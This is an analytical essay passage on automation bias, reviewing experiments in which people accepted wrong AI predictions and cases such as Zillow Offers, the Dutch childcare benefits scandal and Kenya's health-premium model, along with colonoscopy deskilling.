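*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) varied payment but did not combine it with feedback in this way. Its five experiments asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong.

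In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had generated in advance. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and people with it declined 3%.

In later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the first of these, with 812 people, payment reduced the number of questions on which participants asked for advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six. Among people with access to the model, it raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17%. People without access did much better, with 28% right when unpaid and 33% when paid. With or without payment, people with access said "I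 don't know" only 1% to 2% of the time. In a follow-up with 843 people, participants were reminded of the payment before every question, and the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% with the model and from 32% to 41% without it.

Paying participants for accuracy may have had little effect because those with the model already felt sure of their answers, so a bonus gave them little reason to check. Under this payment rule, answering earns money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with access to the model reported an average confidence of 73.5, against 37.7 for those without it. If those numbers are read as percentages, participants with the model were responding sensibly to the payoffs but had badly overestimated their chances of being right.

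The main limit of these experiments is that the model was nearly always wrong, so the drop from 28% to 10% is not an estimate of how AI access affects accuracy in general. If the model had been accurate about the films, the same readiness to answer would have helped. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often answered correctly on all but the hardest question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the result, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what the user knows at the time. Someone who had found chatbots good at film trivia had reason to trust this one, and no easy way to discover that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. The experiments do show that an available answer makes people much less willing to say "I don't know", but whether that is a mistake depends on how often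 the answer is right.

### Time pressure

Having less time to check a chatbot's answers did not lead people to follow more of its wrong ones in the second experiment by Shaw and Nave. Of the 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot. But participants with the limit followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, about the same as the 74.6% in the control group. They followed fewer of its right answers, 67.4% against 80.3%.

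The time limit did affect what happened after people rejected a wrong answer. In an analysis that pooled all three experiments, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points below the usual share. In another 13.8%, they rejected the wrong answer but gave a different wrong one. In the same analysis, the time limit roughly tripled the odds of following the chatbot rather than correcting it, though the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a tenfold increase.

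Much of the harm from the time limit came from making people worse at solving the puzzles on their own. This makes following a fallible system more reasonable, because their own answers are less reliable too. With the limit, participants solved 38.9% of the puzzles when they had the chatbot and 32.6% when they did not. It is uncertain how far this applies to a doctor with a long list of scans, since a countdown on a puzzle differs from fatigue over a whole shift.

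### The first answer seen

Anchoring means judging a case by adjusting from a starting value, and adjusting too little. A buyer who sees a prediction of €12,000 before looking at a car may look for reasons to value it at about €12,000. A direct test would show the same predictions to some people before they judge the case and to others afterwards. None of the experiments in this section made that comparison, though one showed the predictions only after people had judged the case.

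Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave arm and hand X-rays to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each judged three examinations, from a pool of 21, for signs of a fracture or other abnormality. They recorded their own judgement, then saw a map of the image areas that had most influenced the AI system, and then its diagnosis and percentage confidence. The system had done well on its developers' test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

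When the system was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% before any AI feedback to 49.4% after all the feedback, and the qualified radiographers' fell from 68.6% to 64.3%. These falls are small compared with those in experiments that showed the prediction from the start, which is consistent with anchoring. But the comparison is weak, because the tasks, the participants and the accuracy of the systems all differed. The participants had also volunteered through a conference and social media, and over 40% of them viewed the X-rays on a phone. Still, the results show that people sometimes abandon a right answer even after committing to it, which anchoring on the prediction cannot explain.

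In most of the film experiments, participants had to ask for the model's answer, so a wish for help might have explained their behaviour. In their last experiment, with 853 people, Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the answer automatically. Unpaid participants who saw it said "I don't know" to 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for unpaid participants who did not see it. The effect was about as large as when people had to ask. Search engines that place an AI summary above their results also display answers automatically, although those summaries are not wrong nearly every time, as the model's answers were in the experiment.

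### A run of right answers

A good record is a reason to trust a system, but it can also lead people to accept wrong predictions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation bias in mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

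The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 81.3% and 24.8% correctly, and very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists saw a suggestion beside every one of these mammograms, so the gap between the two percentages includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

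The ten correct suggestions were strong evidence that the system was accurate, because a system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the later images, would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. A radiologist who concluded that this system was much better than 70% was reasoning well from a record the experimenters had arranged to mislead her. A tool's record can also mislead in a real clinic if the tool does well for months and then the patients change, which is called a distribution shift.

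Every radiologist in this experiment saw the same run of right answers, so it cannot prove that the run caused over-reliance. Nobody knows how often they would have followed the wrong suggestions without it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but a hospital cannot use its percentages to predict how often this will happen.

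Some evidence suggests that an AI's track record is not the main reason people accept its wrong predictions. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people decided whether to defer to a language model one response at a time, and did not rely on its past performance alone. However, they studied moral dilemmas, where nobody can score earlier answers as they could diagnoses.

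### Fluent and confident wording

Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. The chatbot in the puzzle experiments always gave its wrong answers confidently. Without a hesitant version for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much its tone led people to accept those answers. A test would need to give some people a wrong answer in assured wording and others the same answer in tentative or clumsy wording.

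The experiments show that people can feel surer without being right more often. In the first puzzle experiment, access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them wrong answers more often.

People can over-rely on predictions even without fluent prose. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw only a category. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast cases as text reports without images. Each report came with an estimate of the cancer risk, shown as a percentage with a brief interpretation. Each case had one version with a fitting estimate and another with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and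 each resident saw only one of the two. The residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 84.0% of cases with a fitting estimate and 67.3% of cases with a wrong one.

Giving reasons may not add much either. In the moral-advice experiments, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, and bad reasons may have made it less persuasive. If this holds for predictions too, a poor explanation could help users by giving them something to object to, but a good explanation of a wrong prediction would not. Stated confidence also offers little protection when it is wrong. On one abnormal X-ray in the radiography experiment, the system reported 99.3% confidence in the wrong diagnosis.

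### Shared responsibility

People who decide together sometimes each do less because each expects the other to catch mistakes. A doctor might similarly treat an AI system as a second reader, or feel that a decision it supports will be easier to defend. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that residents in their experiment delegated responsibility in a similar way, relying on the risk estimate for reassurance. When the estimate was wrong, residents put the case in the correct BI-RADS group 93 times out of 150, but in 19.4% of those 93 cases they still chose the next step that the wrong estimate implied.

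The study's own totals do not support this reading well. If 19.4% of the 93 correct categories came with a wrong next step, then 18 had a wrong step and 75 had a right one. Residents chose the right next step 101 times, so the other 26 right steps must have accompanied a wrong category. This second kind of mismatch was therefore more common than the first, although the paper reports it in only 4.3% of evaluations. The researchers also did not vary who would be responsible or ask the residents about responsibility. A resident who orders a biopsy after seeing a high estimate may simply be afraid of missing a cancer.

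It is unclear whether responsibility makes people more or less likely to accept a prediction. Some people are more reluctant to use an algorithm's advice than a colleague's, because an algorithm cannot share the blame if things go wrong. Sánchez points out that a doctor might be liable for following a wrong recommendation, but also for disregarding a right one. Of all the proposed causes, responsibility has the least support from the experiments here.

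### Novices and experts

Three of the medical experiments compared people with different amounts of experience. The table shows how often each group was correct when the AI output was right and when it was wrong.

| Experiment | Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
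| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, next step in written breast cases | Residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Rainey and colleagues, X-rays | Students | 57.3% | 49.4% |
| | Qualified radiographers | 65.2% | 64.3% |

In all three experiments, more experienced people did better with wrong output without rejecting more right output. A generally suspicious user, like Ben with his car prices, would have a higher figure in the last column but a lower one in the column beside it. Experience seems to help people recognise which predictions are wrong. In the breast-case experiment, residents rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave the fitting estimates a median of 5 and the wrong ones a median of 1, while junior residents' medians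 were 4 and 3.

The differences among the X-ray readers are less certain. Students changed their minds after seeing the system's diagnosis in 32.7% of cases, and qualified radiographers did so in 19.3%, a statistically significant difference. The qualified radiographers were also more accurate, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Surprisingly, wrong estimates barely affected residents in their fourth and fifth years but did affect very experienced radiologists. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The residents read a written description of the findings and only had to interpret them, while the radiologists had to find the signs in an image, where a suggestion can change what a reader thinks she sees. The wrong estimates given to the residents were also far from the truth and did not follow a run of correct ones. Chance may have contributed too,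 since each group had only ten residents, and the correct answers came from the agreement of two radiologists rather than from biopsies.

The junior residents' errors were most serious when the case described a cancer. They chose the right next step in 23 of 25 readings when the AI estimate was correct, but in 12 of 25 when it was wrong.

Experts are more likely to make mistakes when a system overlooks something, because there is no suggestion to disagree with. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI system had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This is one of the few results that isolate errors of omission, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the study had so few readers and the cases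 included an unusually large number of AI errors.

Expertise also does little to help people notice faults that do not show in individual cases. Doctors see risk scores for one patient at a time, so even an excellent doctor may not notice that the scores tend to be too high across the clinic. Knowledge of AI does not seem to make people immune either, since wrong advice still misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

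Attitudes and habits of thought affect whether people without special expertise accept wrong predictions. In the first puzzle experiment, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the second experiment, only trust predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

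The car buyers in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* rejected right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, so rejecting correct predictions is also a common mistake. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015, when they found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Algorithm appreciation, which Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019, is the opposite tendency to prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

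Both terms describe a preference between an algorithm and a human adviser, so they differ from under-reliance and over-reliance. A driver may prefer a navigation app to a passenger's directions and still ignore the app too often.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be how people ordinarily take advice when they are unsure.

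In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces, half of them AI-generated, was real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance that participants were told was from either AI or humans. The guidance was right half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two options, so the best response was to ignore it. Among participants given supposed AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among those given supposed human guidance, trust in people made no difference.

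Pearson and colleagues infer that AI guidance may be "uniquely placed" to bias people, which goes further than their result supports. Participants came with their own attitudes, so people who like AI may differ from others in ways that affect how they judge faces. The study also measured the two groups' attitudes with different questionnaires, and the one about AI may have predicted behaviour better. The experiment's evidence that enthusiasm for AI is a risk factor is stronger than its evidence that AI advice misleads people more than human advice does.

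Whether people trust a system too much or too little seems to depend partly on whether they see it fail. They tend to forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's, but in most experiments on over-reliance nobody tells them about the mistakes. In the puzzle experiment, feedback led people to follow more of the chatbot's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, so it did not put them off the chatbot. They could check each new answer for themselves. People who cannot check can respond to a known failure only by trusting every prediction less. This may be why aversion appears in some settings and better judgement in others, though no one has tested that explanation directly.

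People also tend to accept algorithms for routine or numerical questions and to resist them where they think a decision needs empathy or moral judgement. There are exceptions, such as the participants who deferred to a language model on moral dilemmas. People are more willing to use an algorithm that leaves them the final say.

Whether people accept an algorithm's advice also depends on whose opinion they compare it with. They are more likely to reject it in favour of their own opinion than in favour of a stranger's. This may help explain the results of a trial in which 50 doctors, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4, worked through difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, the doctors with access had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors may have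 anchored on their own first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, or may have written poor prompts, but they did not test either explanation.

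## How a wrong prediction becomes a bad decision

Accepting a wrong prediction does harm only if it changes what someone does. A walker who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20% will take it whether the forecast is 40% or 90%, so getting one of those forecasts instead of the other does her no harm. If the forecast is 10% and the true chance is 40%, she leaves the umbrella at home and may get soaked.

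### When an error changes the decision

Meteorologists use the cost-loss model for such choices. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on the ensemble weather system, traces the model to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss L that an event would cause. If the event has probability p, going without protection costs p × L on average. Protection is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, so the user should act when p is greater than C/L.

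For example, a fruit grower can heat her orchard tonight for 10, and a frost would destroy blossom worth 100. She should heat it if the chance of frost is above 10%. A model gives 5% when the true chance is 30%. She believes it and does nothing, so her expected loss is 30 instead of the 10 she would have spent on heating. If the model had given 15%, it would still have been badly wrong, but she would have heated the orchard and the error would have cost her nothing.

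An error in the other direction is cheaper here. If the model gives 30% when the true chance is 5%, she spends 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5. Both forecasts are wrong by 25 percentage points, but one costs her 20 on average and the other costs her 5. When the forecast and the true probability p fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the average cost of the error is

L × |p − C/L|,

and when they fall on the same side it is zero. A forecast of 0% would therefore have cost her no more than one of 9%.

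The same error can hurt one user and leave another unharmed. A neighbour who would have to pay 40 to heat his orchard would not heat it whether the risk was 5% or 30%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the rule to reviewing doubtful answers. If an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not when it costs 40%. If AI weather models forecast 38°C and the heat reaches a record 42°C, a city that opens cooling centres at 40°C will have kept them shut, while one that opens them at 35°C will have them open.

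A more accurate forecast is therefore not always more useful. The Australian research centre CAWCR gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but has little value. It also suggests that forecasters may be justified in predicting fog at airports too often, because the consequences of missing it are so serious. Forecasters could serve the airport just as well by reporting the probability they actually believe, if the airport took precautions even when that probability was low. This would also avoid misleading users for whom errors have different consequences.

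*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes users as taking a forecast "at face value" when they apply the rule without checking whether the probabilities are reliable. A grower who has noticed that frost follows about 30% of the model's 5% forecasts can use 30% in the rule instead and heat the orchard. The rule simplifies by assuming that protection always works and that the user can absorb an occasional large loss, so a grower who would go bankrupt after one frost should act at a lower probability.

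### A check that is not independent

Organisations often count on a person to catch a model's errors. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer working without it would get one in five of those cases wrong. A manager who tested her without the model would expect about 1% of all cases to go wrong. But if seeing the prediction makes her miss four in five of the model's errors, close to the rate at which people in the first puzzle experiment followed the chatbot's wrong answers, the figure is 4%. The gap may widen over the years if regular reliance on the model weakens her skill.

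A reviewer may also check a prediction against the same evidence that produced it. In 2025, police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran the photograph on a fake identity card through facial recognition software, which picked out Angela Lipps, a woman from Tennessee. They passed the result to detectives in neighbouring Fargo, who were investigating a series of bank frauds. According to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, a detective wrote that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. But software that searches a huge collection of faces for the closest match will usually return someone who looks like the suspect, even if it has the wrong person, so the resemblance was weak confirmation.

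The Fargo police chief said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photographs (MPR News, 2026). Bank records cleared Lipps by indicating that she had been in Tennessee at the time, and she left jail in December after more than five months in custody. Part of that time also involved unrelated probation violations, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Lipps has sued the city, which denies that the detective did no further investigation.

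Some reviewers have little freedom to disagree with a prediction. An American tool called nH Predict, from the company naviHealth, estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that internal naviHealth documents set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Under such a target, an employee's agreement with a prediction is no evidence that it was right. The predictions would also look very accurate, because staff were making the stays fit them.

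### Decisions that alter the evidence

Police patrols can produce the same effect without anyone setting a target. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a month, and the police record 30% of offences where they patrol heavily and 10% where they patrol lightly. Old records happen to contain a few more offences from the northern neighbourhood, so a model rates it as riskier and the police send most patrols there. They now record 30 offences a month in the north and 10 in the south. A model retrained on these figures will rate the north as riskier still, although both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime.

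Salon's *AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) describes such tools, which score neighbourhoods from past crime data and send officers to the high-scoring ones. The article does not measure how strongly the patrols distort later data. This distortion should be weaker for burglary and car theft, which victims report themselves, than for drug possession, which police mostly find through their own searches. The article also notes that some researchers dispute that predictive policing leads to more arrests of racial minorities than traditional policing does.

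A decision can also make a correct prediction look wrong. If a warning prompts doctors to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the warning will be recorded as a false alarm. The Epic sepsis model had the reverse problem, because its score rose after doctors had already begun to act.

A decision based on a prediction often prevents anyone from checking whether the prediction was right. Suppose a bank refuses 100 applicants because its model gives each a 40% chance of default, when only 10 of them would have defaulted. The bank never lends to them, so its records contain nothing to contradict the 40%. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, at some cost. Complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over nH Predict allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of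 the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is not the tool's error rate, and the rate among patients who didn't appeal is unknown.

### People who change the inputs

Once people know that a decision depends on a score, they have a reason to change the data used to calculate it. A bank's model might predict that applicants who have kept a steady balance for three months will rarely default. If applicants learn this, some will borrow from relatives to top up their accounts before applying. The bank's data will still be accurate, but a steady balance will no longer show the habit of saving that made it useful for predicting repayment.

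How much people manipulate their inputs depends on how much they gain from a better score and how easily they can change the input. A loan applicant cannot change her age, and hiding a debt is hard if the bank can see it in a credit register. A bank employee who looks only at the score will miss the manipulation, but one who also asks where the money came from might notice it. People who cannot or will not manipulate their inputs may lose out because they look worse than those who do.

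### Many users of one model

Suppose 100 towns must each decide whether to prepare for the same storm. In one case, every town has its own forecaster with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the forecasters' errors are independent. In the other, all the towns follow a single model with the same 5% chance of being wrong.

| | 100 independent forecasters | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of towns that get it wrong | 5 | 5 |
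| Chance that no town gets it wrong | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that at least 10 towns get it wrong | 3% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 get it wrong | practically zero | 5% |

If each town's loss didn't depend on the others', the average total loss would be the same either way. But five unprepared towns can borrow pumps and crews from the other 95, while if all 100 are unprepared, no one nearby can help.

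A similar problem arises when many organisations use the same model to judge the same person. An applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses can try another, but this is unlikely to help if both banks use the same model. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this "outcome homogenisation" and tested for it on standard fairness datasets. Systems that shared training data were more likely to fail the same individuals. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how they adapted it.

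When several organisations use the same model, they can make worse decisions overall, even if the model is more accurate than the method each used before. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can happen when several employers choose from the same candidates. Intuitively, if a shared ranking puts an excellent candidate near the bottom, no employer hires her, but if employers use separate rankings, another employer may rank her higher and hire her. The result is mathematical and doesn't show how often this happens in real hiring.

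Variety also has drawbacks. If the shared storm model were wrong only 1% of the time, the average number of unprepared towns would fall from five to one. Developers could also fix a fault in a shared model for everyone at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against condemning shared algorithms by a quick analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop. It gives more weight to the objection that a variety of methods provides better information. Organisations may not always have to choose between variety and accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that make different predictions about the same individuals.

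### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold houses. It forecast what a house would sell for and based its cash offer to the owner on that forecast, so a forecast that was too high could lead directly to Zillow overpaying.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It then reduced the stated value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). The reduction was about $31,000 for each house it bought that quarter, or roughly 8% of its average sale price. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on houses it had not yet finished buying. In October it stopped signing new contracts, and in November it announced that it would close the business and cut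 about a quarter of its workforce.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices, which he said far exceeded what the company had anticipated. This cannot be the whole explanation, because unpredictable prices should produce errors in both directions, with gains on some houses offsetting losses on others, and Zillow had overpaid by hundreds of millions of dollars overall. Its forecasts may have been generally too high, but a company can also overpay when its forecasts are right on average. Suppose a model values two similar houses at $400,000, when one is worth $380,000 because of damp and the other is worth $420,000. If Zillow offers $400,000 for each, the owner of the damp house accepts and the other owner declines. The two errors cancel out, but Zillow loses $20,000 on the only house it buys. Its published results do not show how much of the loss came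 from this kind of selection.

Another explanation is that Zillow grew faster than it could handle. When it paused purchases in October, it cited a renovation backlog and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). This doesn't explain why Zillow signed contracts at prices that proved too high, though the backlog helps explain why sales fell short, and a house that waits longer for renovation is more exposed to price changes.

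The business was also losing money before the forecasts went badly wrong. Its division lost about $254 million in the first nine months of 2020 and $118 million in the first half of 2021. Even without the $304 million write-down, the division would have lost about $118 million in the third quarter of 2021. Better forecasts would have prevented the largest single loss, but they might not have made the business profitable.

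Managers, not the model, decided to buy three times as many houses as the company sold. If they had bought 1,000 houses, the same average overpayment would have cost about $31 million, and the company might have found the fault before its losses grew so large.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A model played a smaller part in the scandal that brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The tax office used it to score parents' applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The office used the model from April 2013 to July 2020, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and its few dozen indicators included second nationality, as the privacy association IAPP reports. The authorities wrongly labelled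 more than 20,000 parents as fraudsters, and many families had to repay sums they could not afford.

Some of the faults were in the model, which gave higher scores to people with low incomes and used nationality in a discriminatory way. In *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax office should have deleted its data on dual nationality in January 2014, but still had about 1.4 million people recorded as dual nationals in May 2018.

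The score also measured something narrower than officials took it to mean. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model scored applications for the risk of inaccuracy. A parent who enters the wrong number of childcare hours has submitted an inaccurate application but has not necessarily committed fraud. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that the authorities penalised families on mere suspicion of fraud based on the system's risk indicators.

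The training data may have reinforced the bias. If officials had already been checking poorer families or foreign nationals more strictly, they would have found more errors among them, and the model would have learned to flag those groups for more checks. Only a comparison with randomly chosen applications could show how much of the difference in errors between groups was real.

In terms of the cost-loss rule, the model affected the probability that a family would be investigated, while officials and the law determined the size of the loss, which was the amount the family had to repay. For years, the tax office read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who could not document part of her own contribution could lose the whole benefit. If she had received €10,000 and could not account for €500, she might have to return all €10,000.

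The model was not the only cause. In 2012, before the model came into use, Chermaine Leysner received a demand to repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008, Politico reports. According to BTW Media, parliamentary inquiries found failures in the executive, the legislature and the courts, and the tax office also selected people by nationality outside the model. The figure of 20,000 parents is therefore not a count of the model's errors.

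Without the model, officials would probably have found another way to single out many of the same families. If the recovery rule had been proportionate, the same biased model would still have caused unfair investigations, but far fewer ruinous debts. The rule and the officials who applied it therefore seem to have caused most of the financial damage, while the model helped determine who suffered it. The wider problem continued after the government fell. In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority said that "very little has changed" (DutchNews.nl, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

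### Health insurance premiums in Kenya

Since October 2024, Kenya's Social Health Authority has used a model to set public health insurance premiums for millions of households. Most Kenyan workers have no payslips, so the model predicts a household's income from 43 facts about it, such as its roof, its toilet and whether it owns a radio. The household must pay 2.75% of the predicted income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month.

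Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom working with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian, rebuilt the model from the survey and the list of variables the authority had disclosed. The reporters tested their version on households they had left out of the training data. It overestimated the financial means of 80% of the poorest households and underestimated those of most of the wealthiest.

This pattern arises because linear regression predicts what is typical of households that give the same answers. A family much poorer than its roof and radio suggest gets a prediction that is too high. The rebuilt rural model explained 46% of the variation in the logarithm of household spending per person. On that logarithmic scale, its predictions therefore lie, on average, 46% of the way from the mean to a household's actual spending. A rural household that spends half the typical amount would get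 an average prediction of about 73% of the typical amount (0.5^0.46), which is 45% too high. One that spends twice the typical amount would get a prediction about 31% too low.

The minimum premium makes some of these errors harmless. Any household with a predicted income below about 10,900 shillings a month pays the minimum of 300, so raising a prediction from 4,000 to 8,000 doesn't change the premium. Raising it from 8,000 to 24,000 increases the premium from 300 to 660.

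The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) follows Grace, a volunteer who helps poor families in Nairobi register. She reports that the system charges most of them 650 shillings a month. Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living, broke her leg and urgently needed an operation. She had to find 7,800 shillings, a full year's premium, and her friends raised less than half of it. The hospital sent her home and operated a week later.

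Officials knew about the fault before the launch. The consultancy IDinsight had warned that the survey was out of date and included very few of the poorest households, and that the model was "highly likely to miscalculate". David Khaoya, an economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government had chosen to assess wealthy households correctly even if that meant overcharging poor ones. He reasoned that a rich person who paid too little would never report it, while a poor person who paid too much could appeal. An engineer said the government had also asked for a way to make people contribute more. The overcharging was therefore partly a policy choice, and better checking by staff would not have prevented it.

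Appeals did not always correct the errors. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay while pregnant and used the automated appeal line, which rejected her appeal without giving a reason.

According to Nairobi Leo, the authority defends the model as equitable and says other countries widely use the same approach. It also argues that the old system favoured wealthier people. Informal workers who joined that system paid a flat 500 shillings a month, so a poor household that now pays 300 is better off. Lighthouse Reports did not compare the model with a flat fee or any other alternative, and its reconstruction of the model may differ from the version in use. Households enter their own answers, so some may hide a radio or describe a poorer house to lower their premium. The authority says it tries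 to take the information from government databases instead. Nobody has published figures on how common false answers are.

In March 2026, Kenya's High Court ruled that the rollout was premature and had denied patients critical care, including dialysis and cancer treatment. The ruling also covered incomplete registration and unfinished digital systems, so it does not show how many of those patients went untreated because of a wrong prediction. The court kept the scheme in place to avoid disrupting the health service, but ordered the government to introduce fair means-testing and an accessible way to complain, according to allAfrica's *Court Rebukes Govt Over Hurried Shif Rollout, Demands Quarterly Progress Reports*.

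## How regular reliance weakens the ability to check

A reviewer who catches few of a model's errors may catch even fewer after years of working with it. Suppose a loan officer judges 40 applications a week until her bank buys a system that decides the 36 clear ones and passes her the four it cannot settle. She now judges about 200 applications a year instead of 2,000, nearly all of them hard. With less practice, she becomes less sure of her own judgement and starts to follow the system's score on the hard cases too, so she practises even less.

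### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argued that operators of automated industrial plants can lose the skills they need when the automation fails. Designers who think human operators are unreliable try to automate their work, but leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Operators must also take over when the automatic system fails, which requires manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to work out what went wrong. An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when it fails.

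Checking an AI prediction mostly takes cognitive skill, and poor performance without the system does not prove that this skill has faded. A doctor who misses a growth when her AI system is off may have lost some of her ability to spot growths, or she may have looked less carefully because she is used to having help. A trainee may never have learned to spot them. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the loss of competence that clinicians already had, caused by less independent practice. This definition excludes carelessness and skills never acquired, which need different remedies.

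### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall was statistically significant, and it remained so after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

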